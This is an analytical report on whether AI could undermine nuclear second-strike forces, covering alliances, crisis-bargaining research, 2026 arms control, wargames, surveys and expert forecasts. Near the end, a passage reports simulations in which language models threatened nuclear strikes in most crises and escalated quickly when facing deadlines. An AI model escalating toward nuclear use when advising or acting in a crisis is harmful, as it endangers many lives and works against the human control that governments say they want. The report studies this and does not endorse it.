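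The public record also can't show everything states do to protect their forces. The cheapest ways to defeat AI detection include changing a convoy's schedule, cutting radio traffic, and designing a decoy to mislead image-recognition software. An outside analyst would probably miss all of these, whereas satellite images exposed China's silo fields within months of construction starting.

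## Evidence on whether rivals would ally or make concessions

A rival that cannot restore its second-strike capability in time can still seek allies or make concessions. Russia and China have worked together on nuclear matters for years, so there is some public record of how much each will help the other. Concessions are less well documented, and the best evidence comes from political scientists who have counted how often states with more nuclear weapons got what they wanted.

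### What Russia, China and North Korea have done together

Russia has contributed most directly to China's second strike by helping it detect an attack. In October 2019 Vladimir Putin told a conference in Sochi that Russian industry was helping China build a missile-warning system. He added that only Russia and the United States had a complete one, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Exports Its Missile Early Warning Knowhow to China*. Dahlgren (2019), in *Russia Aiding China On Missile Early Warning System*, pointed out that the details were unknown. Dmitri Trenin, in the Carnegie Moscow Center's *What are the implications of the early warning missile system*, inferred that China was not buying a finished system. He expected Russia to help with radars, satellites and data centres, which could let China launch on warning. China has since improved its warning sensors, but outsiders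 can't tell how much Russia helped.

China and Russia's joint patrols are much easier to see. On 27 June 2026 they flew their eleventh joint bomber patrol, over the Sea of Japan, the East China Sea and the western Pacific (Xinhua, *Chinese, Russian militaries conduct 11th joint strategic air patrol*, 2026). *U.S. F-35As and Japanese F-15Js Intercept Massive Russian and Chinese Bomber Patrol* (Satam, 2026) reports that American and Japanese fighters intercepted the six-hour flight, which included Russian Tu-95 and Chinese H-6 bombers, Russian Tu-142 submarine hunters and fighters from both countries. A Chinese expert drew attention to the electronic warfare aircraft and aerial refuelling (China Military, *China, Russia conduct 11th joint strategic air patrol*, 2026). The two navies have patrolled the Pacific together since 2021, and in August 2025 Russia announced their first joint submarine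 patrol.

Bombers are the easiest part of a nuclear force to destroy on the ground, so the flights do little for either country's ability to retaliate and are mainly a political signal. Joint work on hunting submarines could be more useful, because both countries need to keep American attack submarines away from their missile submarines.

Russia and China also object to American policy in nearly the same words. In June 2019 they jointly condemned the pursuit of military advantage "to ensure absolute security", according to a South China Morning Post article, which also described China's nuclear inferiority as a powerful reason for its interest in Russia. In another joint statement in May 2025, they attacked Golden Dome and American plans to destroy missiles before launch. But if one of them is threatened, their 2001 friendship treaty requires them only to consult, and neither has promised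 to fight for the other.

Putin and Kim Jong Un signed a treaty in Pyongyang in June 2024 under which, if another state invades Russia or North Korea, the other must immediately provide military help with all the means it has. The treaty also provides for cooperation on space technology and AI. Within months, North Korea had sent more than 10,000 soldiers to fight Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region. South Korean officials say Russia supplied air-defence missiles in return. Theirs is the only one of these partnerships that has led one country to fight for the other, but the enemy was Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons.

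### What a coalition could add to a second strike

Sharing warning data with Russia could give China's leaders longer to deliberate. Missiles fired at China from American silos would fly over the Arctic and then Russia, so Russian radars could detect them some minutes before Chinese ones. But China would have to rely on Russia for accurate data when an attack seemed to be under way, and a shared network would give intruders another way into the warning system.

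A US attack on China could also draw in Russia without any commitment between the two countries, because silo-based missiles fired from the United States would fly over Russia. Russian officers would have only minutes to establish that the missiles would pass overhead and were not an attack that Russia's doctrine would let it answer at once. The United States could reduce that danger by attacking from submarines instead.

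Each partner also has technology the other lacks. Chinese AI models could help Russia plan decoy movements or look for flaws in its own command network, while Russia has more experience with quiet submarines. In September 2024 Kurt Campbell, then the US deputy secretary of state, said Russia was sharing submarine and missile technology with China in return for support for its war in Ukraine.

A coalition would also give the AI leader more targets to destroy. At two warheads per silo, attacking China's new silo fields would take 640 warheads, and adding Russia's roughly 130 silos would raise the total to 900. That is more than half of what New START allowed, and it doesn't include warheads for mobile launchers, submarine bases or command posts. If the attacker had a 90 per cent chance of disarming each country, and those chances were independent, it would have an 81 per cent chance of disarming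 both. They would be less independent if the partners shared decoys and procedures.

This matters only if the attacker believes it would have to fight both countries. If China would stand aside to save itself, the United States could ignore China's silos and attack Russia alone. In the Cold War, America's allies worried that the United States would stand aside too. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. The United States tried to reassure its allies by keeping troops and nuclear weapons in Europe. Russia and China have no comparable forces on each other's territory.

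Even a doubtful Chinese promise to retaliate on Russia's behalf could add some deterrence. Suppose a country leading in AI would attack Russia if the risk of retaliation were no more than 10 per cent. A 6 per cent chance that Russia could still retaliate would not stop it. Adding an independent 5 per cent chance that China would retaliate would raise the total risk to about 10.7 per cent, which would be enough to stop the attack. But an attacker who took China's promise seriously would also have a reason to strike China at the same time.

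### Why the partners might not trust each other

In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened to destroy China's nuclear sites. Relations are far better now, but each country still guards the secrets that would matter most in an alliance against an AI leader. In 2020 Russia charged Valery Mitko, an Arctic scientist who had lectured in China, with giving China secret information about underwater sound and submarine detection. He denied it. In 2025 *The New York Times* reported on an internal document from Russia's security service that described Chinese intelligence as an enemy.

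Russia and China are unlikely to help protect each other's mobile launchers from detection, because they would have to reveal much about where their launchers are hidden and how the crews communicate. Helping with radars is much safer because radar sites are visible from space anyway.

Russia's and China's interests also differ. Russia sells weapons to India, China's rival, and its treaty with North Korea gives Kim Jong Un less reason to listen to Beijing. China has more to lose than Russia from a break with Western markets. The country leading in AI could exploit these differences by offering one of them a separate deal, and the partner that felt safer might take it. So a coalition would probably help with early warning and technology, which the two already share to some extent, but probably not produce a nuclear guarantee.

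### Whether nuclear superiority wins crises

If allies are not enough, a rival might make concessions. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) used brinkmanship theory to predict that the side with fewer nuclear weapons would concede more often.

He tested this on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1946 to 2001. Some crises involved more than two states, so there were 26 pairs of opponents. He entered each pair once from each side, for 52 observations. The state with the larger arsenal won in 14 of the 26 pairs, and the state with the smaller one won in 5. In a regression that controlled for conventional strength, second-strike capability and the stakes, superiority was also associated with winning.

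Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, reached the opposite conclusion in the same journal issue. They studied compellent threats, in which a state demands that another change something and threatens force if it refuses. Their data cover 210 such threats from 1918 to 2001, including many by states without nuclear weapons. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

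In *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book, nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and others 32 per cent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 per cent. The gap between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no longer statistically significant once Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for other factors. Nuclear states also backed threats with a show of force about as often as other states did (78 per cent against 74), which fits poorly with the idea that superiority makes them bolder.

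The results differ mainly because the studies count different things. Kroenig's crises come from a general database in which, according to Sechser and Fuhrmann, about 85 per cent of entries contain no coercive threat. One is the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo, which counts as an American victory over the Soviet Union because American aircraft carried the Belgian rescuers and Moscow complained. Counting pairs of states rather than crises also affects the results. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, a reply to Kroenig on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Sechser and Fuhrmann say that the stronger and weaker sides did about equally well across the 20 crises.

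Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reanalysed Kroenig's data in *Survivability not Superiority*. They corrected an error in how he had grouped related observations and adjusted for the small sample. These changes raised the probability of seeing so strong a link by chance, if nuclear superiority made no difference, from 0.3 per cent to about 7 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent cut-off. The side with nuclear superiority also had conventional superiority in all but two pairs, so the data can hardly separate the effects of the two.

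Sechser and Fuhrmann's comparison has a weakness of its own, because stronger states may ask for more. Another Duck of Minerva post gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute and weak states demand 30 per cent. Both succeed half the time, but the strong states win three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear states made threats over bigger issues less often than other states did. About half of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent for other states. This answers only part of the objection, because a territorial dispute can involve a small island or half a country.

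*Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) argues that both sides of the debate have drawn unwarranted conclusions, because most of the cases had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. It identifies only ten demands since 1945 that were backed by an actual nuclear threat, explicit or implied. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the threat over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

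| | Crises between nuclear states | Military threats by any state | Nuclear threats only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Downes and Glaser |
| Cases | 20 crises, 26 pairs | 210 threats | 10 threats |
| Main result | Stronger side won 14 pairs, weaker side 5 | Nuclear challengers succeeded in 20%, others in 32% | 3 succeeded |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Soviet victory | Soviet failure | One failure, one success |

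### Whether any case resembles a disarming threat

Both large datasets contain states without a secure second strike. Kroenig recorded whether each state had one, and many of the targets in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data had no nuclear weapons. But neither study measured whether the challenger could have destroyed the target's nuclear forces, which is what a rival would fear from a state that led in AI.

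The reanalysis of Kroenig's data by Higgins and colleagues comes closest to testing how much losing a second strike would hurt a state. Having an assured second strike was associated with winning crises under nearly every method they tried, while having the larger arsenal was not. If that is right, a rival that lost its second strike would be in a much worse position than one that only had a smaller arsenal. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises.

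The cases involving states without nuclear weapons suggest that being unable to retaliate does not make a state give in. In 1968 North Korea refused American demands to return a captured spy ship, the *Pueblo*, and in 1979 Iran refused to release American hostages. Both could be confident that the United States would not use nuclear weapons over such issues. A Russian government would be less confident of this in a crisis with a country that led in AI. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats fail partly because few military tasks require nuclear weapons, but one exception they mention is destroying hardened targets, which is a large part of a disarming strike.

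China's position in 1969 is the best historical match for this scenario. In March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island and killed about 30 soldiers. Moscow wanted China to resume border talks. Soviet leaders believed they could destroy China's small arsenal in a first strike, according to Downes and Glaser, and in June Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites. China still refused to talk. In August, Soviet diplomats asked other governments, including the US government, how they would react to a strike on those sites, and the director of the CIA leaked the inquiry. Chinese leaders then feared an imminent attack, dropped a precondition and agreed to negotiate.

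After that, China made no concessions in the talks and kept its troops on the island. Its leaders left Beijing for a time and put the armed forces on alert, and within three years Mao received President Nixon. China thus responded to a disarming threat with a minor concession, a military alert and a new partner. This is only one case, but it is more informative than the averages. It suggests that a threatened rival would concede enough to end the immediate danger and use the time to become stronger. However, the Soviet demand was modest, and China might have behaved differently if Moscow had asked for territory.

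Surprise could make larger concessions more likely. A state normally considers the nuclear balance before entering a crisis and stays out if it expects to lose. The states that do enter therefore tend to be evenly matched in strength and determination, which is one reason the nuclear balance is a poor predictor of crisis outcomes. Downes and Glaser expect the balance to matter more when the nuclear threat comes as a shock, as it did to Japan in 1945. Historians still disagree, however, about how far the atomic bombs or the Soviet invasion of Manchuria caused Japan's surrender. A secret AI breakthrough could produce the same kind of shock if the rival learned of it during a crisis.

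A rival that already knew it was vulnerable might stop provoking disputes, and its restraint would not appear in either dataset. Downes and Glaser doubt that states have made major concessions of this kind without anyone noticing. Smaller concessions, such as dropping a plan to blockade an island, would be almost impossible to detect.

The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that superiority is irrelevant to a state with enough surviving weapons to retaliate. This would not reassure a rival facing an AI leader, because the rival would have lost that ability to retaliate.

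### Treaties, pledges and talks in 2026

A rival would usually prefer limits on both sides to conceding alone, but most of the agreements that set such limits have ended. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House attributes this to the war in Ukraine and American worries about whether the US arsenal was large enough, given China's buildup. A treaty with Russia alone has difficulty winning support in Washington if it leaves China free to expand its arsenal. In May 2026 the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without agreement, even though the chair had cut the draft down to basic principles.

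Governments have found it easier to agree that people should control nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France said so in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed it together in November 2024. Russia joined neither statement. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or rules or held sustained talks on how to apply it. He wants a formal commitment, ideally binding, and technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation.

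These pledges would do little to protect a threatened second strike. They cover the decision to launch, so they rule out fully automated retaliation, which a weak rival may want more than the AI leader does. They do not stop the leader from using AI to find the rival's launchers, provided a person orders the attack. They also allow predelegated launch authority and, arguably, Perimeter if its crew still has to act.

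The United States and China have begun to discuss AI more broadly. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

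The incident channel may be the most useful result. If Chinese officers found an intruder in their command network during a crisis, Beijing could use the channel to ask Washington about it before assuming an attack was coming. Washington would have little reason to answer honestly if the intruder was American, but even a denial might gain some time.

### What could persuade an AI leader to accept limits

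A country that leads in AI has reasons to refuse limits on its advantage. It would want to keep its tracking software for conventional wars. Inspectors could not confirm that it had stopped using the software against nuclear forces without seeing some of its most secret intelligence work. It also might not trust the rival to keep its side of the bargain. Perry World House adds that governments like to keep their options open while a technology is new.

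The United States could become more willing to accept limits if it expected its lead to be short. It accepted the ABM Treaty when it doubted its own missile defence. Similarly, if it expected China to match its submarine-tracking software within a year, it might prefer limits that also protected American submarines. It would have much less reason to agree if it expected to stay ahead for decades.

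The rival's dangerous responses could also persuade the leader to give up its advantage. Suppose the advantage is worth 10 points a year to the leader, and an accidental nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 points. If the advantage drives the rival to adopt launch on warning or predelegate launch authority, and this raises the annual risk of war by more than 1 percentage point, the leader would be better off without the advantage. But the rival has an incentive to exaggerate that risk, and a leader that suspected exaggeration might hold out until a false alarm or a near miss showed that the danger was real.

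A bargain would probably have to cover things both sides can count. The leader could limit its orbiting interceptors or keep its attack submarines out of agreed waters. In return, the rival could cap its warheads and keep some of them off their missiles, though this would leave its remaining forces more exposed to a surprise attack. The leader would keep its software, so the rival would have to judge whether its remaining weapons could survive an attack that used it.

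## What experiments and wargames show

No government has yet had to judge whether its nuclear forces could survive an attack guided by superior AI, but researchers have used wargames and survey experiments to put people in similar positions. They can change one detail, such as whether a team's command network is vulnerable, and compare what people do.

### A game about vulnerable nuclear command

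*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the wargame closest to this problem, which ran from 2018 to 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country, Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, was equally strong, and both had nuclear weapons. Of the players, 71 per cent were American, more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16 per cent were nuclear specialists.

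In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region of Our State, takes control of the region and threatens to keep it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades and mobilises its nuclear forces, and the players learn that it is considering using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some teams had a "vulnerability", meaning that Other State had the same kind of weapon against them and they did not know how to fix the weakness. Others had both or neither. A team with only the vulnerability was roughly in the position of a rival facing an AI leader, and a team with only the exploit was in the leader's.

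| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario | Plans to delegate or automate launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% | None quoted |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | At least one team |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None | At least three teams |
| Neither | 28% | None | None quoted |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, nine of 97 teams did, and all nine had an exploit. If half the teams had an exploit and it made no difference, the chance of all nine being in that half would be about one in 500. The link between exploits and nuclear use is therefore probably real, although the gap between 21 and 11 per cent amounts to only two or three teams. The evidence linking exploits to alerts is weaker. In the first scenario, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about one time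 in five. In the second, almost 90 per cent of teams with an exploit went on alert, compared with roughly three-quarters of the others.

Exploits seem to have mattered because they made counterforce look feasible. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about destroying or disabling Other State's nuclear forces, and 39 of them planned a cyber attack on its nuclear command. Teams did not know how long their access would last, which gave them a reason to use it quickly and follow it with air strikes or special forces. Among teams with only the exploit, 45 per cent used it in the first scenario and 82 per cent in the second. Nearly a third of the teams without an exploit included one in their second plan anyway.

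Players trusted their own cyber weapon much more than the enemy's, although the handouts described both in nearly the same words. Most of these players were willing to rely on a weapon that nobody had tested. Nikita Lalwani may therefore be too optimistic in doubting that a president would trust an AI system to locate every Chinese weapon.

The vulnerable teams were more cautious. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about using nuclear weapons. Several doubted that their weapons would work. But few teams in any group wanted to surrender the disputed region.

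This is evidence against the prediction that a threatened state will fire first for fear of losing its weapons, but the result may depend on the kind of threat. A team that doubts its launch orders will get through has little reason to rely on a first strike. A rival that expects the AI leader to find and destroy its working launchers within the hour has a stronger reason to fire early, but the game did not test that situation.

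Some vulnerable teams also planned to delegate control of their weapons. One emphasised "dead hand" orders, and another wanted to disconnect its command network and let its forces operate autonomously. A team with both the exploit and the vulnerability gave lower commanders authority to retaliate against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on nuclear command, and planned to tell Other State about this. North Korea's 2022 law contains a similar threat.

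Schneider and colleagues write that "many" teams turned to predelegation or automation, but they give examples instead of a rate. The response form in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* listed 16 actions, including nuclear alert and nuclear attack, but not predelegation or automation. Teams that chose these measures had to think of them and write them in, which makes the examples more striking. Other teams might also have chosen them if the form had listed them.

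The game also gave players a simpler problem than a real rival would face. The two countries were equal in everything except cyber weapons, no opponent responded to the teams' moves, and teams with a vulnerability knew about it. Schneider and colleagues made the cyber weapon stronger than they thought likely, since it would work only against a highly centralised command network with very few backups.

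Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, explains that a nuclear command network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but an attacker can be more confident of disabling it and so has more reason to escalate deliberately. A network with many small nodes and several routes between them is harder to disable, but it costs more and is less efficient. If it also serves conventional forces, its complexity makes accidents more likely. A rival could therefore add routes for its launch orders without giving more people the authority to issue them, which would be safer than predelegation but take longer.

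A general lead in AI may influence people less than a specific threat to their weapons. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran randomised crisis games for players with at least ten years of national security experience. It varied what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI across its national security system. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, differences in the level of AI had no observable effect on strategy. Players may not have known how to act on such broad information, whereas being told that the enemy can block their launch orders would give them an obvious problem to solve.

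### How people react to automated nuclear threats

A state might automate launch both to guarantee retaliation and to make its threats more believable. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested how automation affects the people being threatened. They registered their predictions, then surveyed two samples of the British public and 117 members of Parliament.

The scenario was set in 2030. Everyone first read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. This warning did not mention nuclear weapons. In a second version, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used them. Some people read that Putin would make the final decision to launch, and others that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors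 detected NATO missiles or aircraft. The MPs read both the Putin and the AI accounts, in random order.

Making the threat explicit had a large effect on the first public sample. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line was 35 per cent after the vague warning and 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for still using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

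The effect of automation was less consistent. This table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that left the decision to Putin.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (0.6 points higher) |
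| Willingness to cross Putin's line | Lower; strong opposition rose from 11% to 20% | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant | Support 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (1.6 points higher) |

The second public survey was a harder test because it left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. That sentence may have caused some of the effect on willingness to back down.

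The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent under either explicit threat. This is harder to explain, since brinkmanship theory expects people to back down from an automated threat because they find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was in control, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. The nine-point difference represents only about ten MPs, so another survey could easily find a smaller or larger one.

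Schwartz and Horowitz write in their August 2026 article that automation made the threats more credible and people more willing to back down. This simplifies the results, since only the first public sample clearly showed both effects.

Explicit threats also caused a backlash. In the public samples, they made Russia seem more dangerous, increased support for significantly higher defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not make this backlash significantly worse. The backlash could still hurt a rival that was behind in AI, because the AI leader might spend the extra money on missile defence or better tracking.

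These surveys measure how targets react to an automated threat, not whether a government afraid of losing its second strike would automate. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to do so. In their scenario, Russia uses automation to protect a conquest, whereas a rival afraid for its second strike would more likely threaten to retaliate for an attack on its nuclear forces. That threat is already fairly believable, so automation might add less to it.

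The scenario also removed a practical difficulty by having British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Russia had switched the system on. A real rival would have to prove that its system was on without revealing how it worked. If the country leading in AI had broken into the rival's command network, it might also believe it could disable the system.

### How trailing states behaved in AI-race games

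Games about an AI race contain more evidence on attacking the source of a lead. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the United States, China and technology companies racing to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, the teams choose their actions without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator decides what happens.

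In the wargames, races often narrowed to an American bloc and a Chinese bloc, with the losing bloc using military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. China sometimes attacked when the race had narrowed to two American companies that were neglecting safety. In nearly all the games, someone stole AI models or research secrets. Late negotiations usually failed to find terms that both governments could accept. When teams reached a hasty agreement, someone often broke it, which led to cyber or military conflict in the last minutes of the game.

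This seems to support the theories that predict preventive attack, but Moscow never attacked the source of an American lead during the Cold War. The game's design may explain part of the difference. Its rules treat the most advanced AI as decisive, so a losing team has little reason to hold back. The session also ends soon after the last move starts a war, so the players don't have to live through it.

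The players were also unusually likely to take advanced AI seriously. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. A real government might doubt that its opponent's AI was decisive, or realize it too late. The game therefore shows how a trailing state might act if its leaders already believed that losing the AI race meant losing everything.

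Gruetzemacher and two of his co-authors designed, ran and interpreted the game, as they acknowledge. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they report patterns instead of counting how often trailing states attacked. The game represents military strength as a single "hard power" score, with no separate nuclear forces, so it provides no evidence about launch on warning or predelegation.

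The facilitators came away more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They also came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. A rival would want roughly this guarantee from an AI leader, although bargaining theory suggests that the rival would not trust it.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

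Some researchers have replaced the human players with language models. In *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), King's College London describes games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in which models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. *Shall we play a game*, also from King's, reports that GPT-5.2 was reliably passive in open-ended games but escalated rapidly to nuclear use when it faced a deadline. League and Dawson (2026) ran a simulated crisis between two nuclear states with AI players and concluded in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody knows why such models escalate. An article in War on the Rocks notes that human players bring professional beliefs and a tolerance for risk shaped by their careers. A model has no career or country to lose, so its choices are poor evidence of what the Chinese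 or Russian leadership would do. Those choices would matter more if governments relied on such models for advice in a crisis.

### From players to governments

Randomised games and surveys are best at showing whether a change in circumstances makes people more or less likely to do something, and much worse at showing how often governments would do it. The 21 per cent rate of nuclear use among teams with only an exploit therefore does not mean that one in five AI leaders would start a nuclear war.

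The choice of players can matter as much as the scenario. In the first scenario of the cyber game, none of the seven teams at Tufts University went on nuclear alert, while seven of 12 did in Argentina, where most players were naval officers. That gap is much bigger than the one between teams with and without exploits, although the groups are small. A session in Bangkok followed a meeting of experts from India and Pakistan, which are nuclear rivals. Two of its three teams went on alert, but three teams are too few to show whether such players behave differently.

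Western players may also misjudge what a rival is willing to risk. Schneider and colleagues noticed that Americans struggled to understand why a country would fight over the disputed region unless it contained a strategic asset. Many focused on a port mentioned only in the background booklet. People who think this way could easily underestimate the risks China would accept over Taiwan.

A game in which teammates argue as equals may also make an authoritarian rival look more cautious than it would be. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for pushing to use nuclear weapons, but Xi Jinping's or Kim Jong Un's advisers would find it much harder to remove their leader.

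It is hard to tell whether the lack of real consequences makes players more or less aggressive than real leaders would be. Players can gamble because nobody will die, but they can also hold back because they will not lose their country or be overthrown if the other side wins. A leader who expected a rival with superior AI to overthrow their government might take risks that a player would refuse.

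The cyber game took about three hours, so it could show how people might act in a crisis but not whether a government would spend ten years building submarines. Games can still influence such decisions by changing what officials believe. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recounts that Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that escalation could be controlled. If Russian and Chinese officials play similar games about AI, the lessons they draw would be better evidence of their plans than the choices of mostly Western volunteers.

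## What specialists on AI and nuclear strategy forecast

Forecasters have to judge whether AI will threaten a rival's second strike and how much notice the rival would get, whereas wargame players are given the threat as a premise. Most forecasters expect AI to help an attacker find nuclear weapons, and most expect threatened states to respond, but they disagree about whether the attacker's new ability or the response will come first.

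### What RAND's experts expected in 2017

RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017, with 15 to 19 participants each, on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. The nuclear specialists and AI researchers who attended broadly agreed that advanced AI could badly damage nuclear stability, but Geist and Lohn report that the participants could not agree on how.

Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions into three camps. "Complacents" thought that finding launchers or advising leaders in a nuclear crisis would stay too hard for AI, partly because there was too little good data. "Alarmists" thought that even a tracking system that barely worked could push a rival into building more weapons or striking first. "Subversionists" expected states to fool each other's AI. A rival could protect its launchers that way, but an attacker might also come to believe it could hide a first strike from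 the rival's warning system.

In one discussion of tracking, a group made up mostly of nuclear experts concluded that AI could let a state find and target its opponent's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed because opponents can manipulate a machine-learning system's inputs. Since then, AI specialists seem to have become more worried than nuclear specialists. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, describes a great deal of hype about AI and deterrence, especially among people who work in AI.

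The workshops' scenarios were roughly right about the direction of nuclear politics. In one, New START collapsed and Russia gained a significant lead in strategic weapons by the early 2030s. In another, China slowly caught up with Russia and the United States. New START has now expired, but Russia has not pulled ahead. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, though it is still by far the smallest of the three.

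AI has advanced quickly. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 an AI system could play parts of a military wargame better than any person. In 2026, AI systems can already break into hardened computer networks without help, but no public evidence shows that they can track a missile launcher across Siberia.

Geist and Lohn considered both steady progress and a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and treated them almost alike because either would bring AI to about the same level over more than two decades. But a rival would have 20 years to build new forces if progress were steady, and could be left with only its existing forces if AI improved suddenly.

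They also showed why software alone would not be enough to destroy mobile launchers. Even if the attacker knew a launcher's exact location when firing from a submarine ten minutes away, it would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, to cover the area the launcher could reach before they arrived. Covering Russia's 198 road-mobile launchers would take 594 of the larger warheads. One or two warheads per launcher could be enough if delivered by cruise missiles fired from close by, but the attacker would have to station the missiles near the launchers, where the rival would probably notice them.

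### Why deterrence might survive, and at what price

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani expect nuclear deterrence to survive. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), they argue that an attacker would have to find the rival's missile-carrying trucks and submarines and destroy them along with the silos, all at nearly the same moment and without a rehearsal. The rival would only have to disrupt part of the plan, often with simple tools such as netting.

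The forecast depends on rivals using those tools in time. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that things would have to go wrong for a nuclear state not to pay close attention to the survival of its forces. But he accepts that the Soviet Union was slow to protect its submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, which gave the US Navy an advantage. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly suggests that threatened states may use the new technologies to restore the balance, but says it is not yet clear how.

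Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect a rival's response to be dangerous. The rival would probably build more warheads, put more of them on trucks and drive the trucks faster. One countermeasure could also lead to another. If launcher crews stay off the radio to avoid interception, headquarters may be unable to reach them in a war, and so has a reason to let them decide when to fire. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think accidents and escalation are especially likely in states with less money and experience, such as India and Pakistan.

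The United States keeps a much larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does, so a breakthrough in submarine detection could hurt it most if the technology spread to other countries.

The Modern War Institute also expects AI to speed up the contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them, without ending it. It thinks any lead will be brief and hard to measure at the time. That uncertainty could encourage each side to build more weapons, but it could also make an attacker less willing to risk a first strike.

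Winter-Levy and Lalwani make one large exception, which would apply if AI took over AI research completely. Its abilities could then improve so suddenly that rivals would have no time to adapt.

### Forecasts that leave less time

Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, thinks some of the change has already happened. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), he writes that until quite recently nobody could reliably track moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. He argues that AI can now track them by combining sensors in space, drones, computer vision and hacked phones.

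His example is the phone app that American car insurers give customers a discount for using. The insurer uses data on speed, braking and location to learn how a customer normally drives, and can tell when a teenager has borrowed the car. An intelligence agency could learn the habits of a launcher crew in a similar way.

Bracken's analogy explains well how AI could use scraps of data, but the driver in it agreed to install the app. A missile crew can leave its phones at the base, and a submarine on patrol sends no phone signal. The missile crew would still have habits, though. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, warned in an interview for an OpenAI study that enemies could find American forces through patterns in how they operate. Bracken's argument is therefore much more convincing for missile trucks than for submarines.

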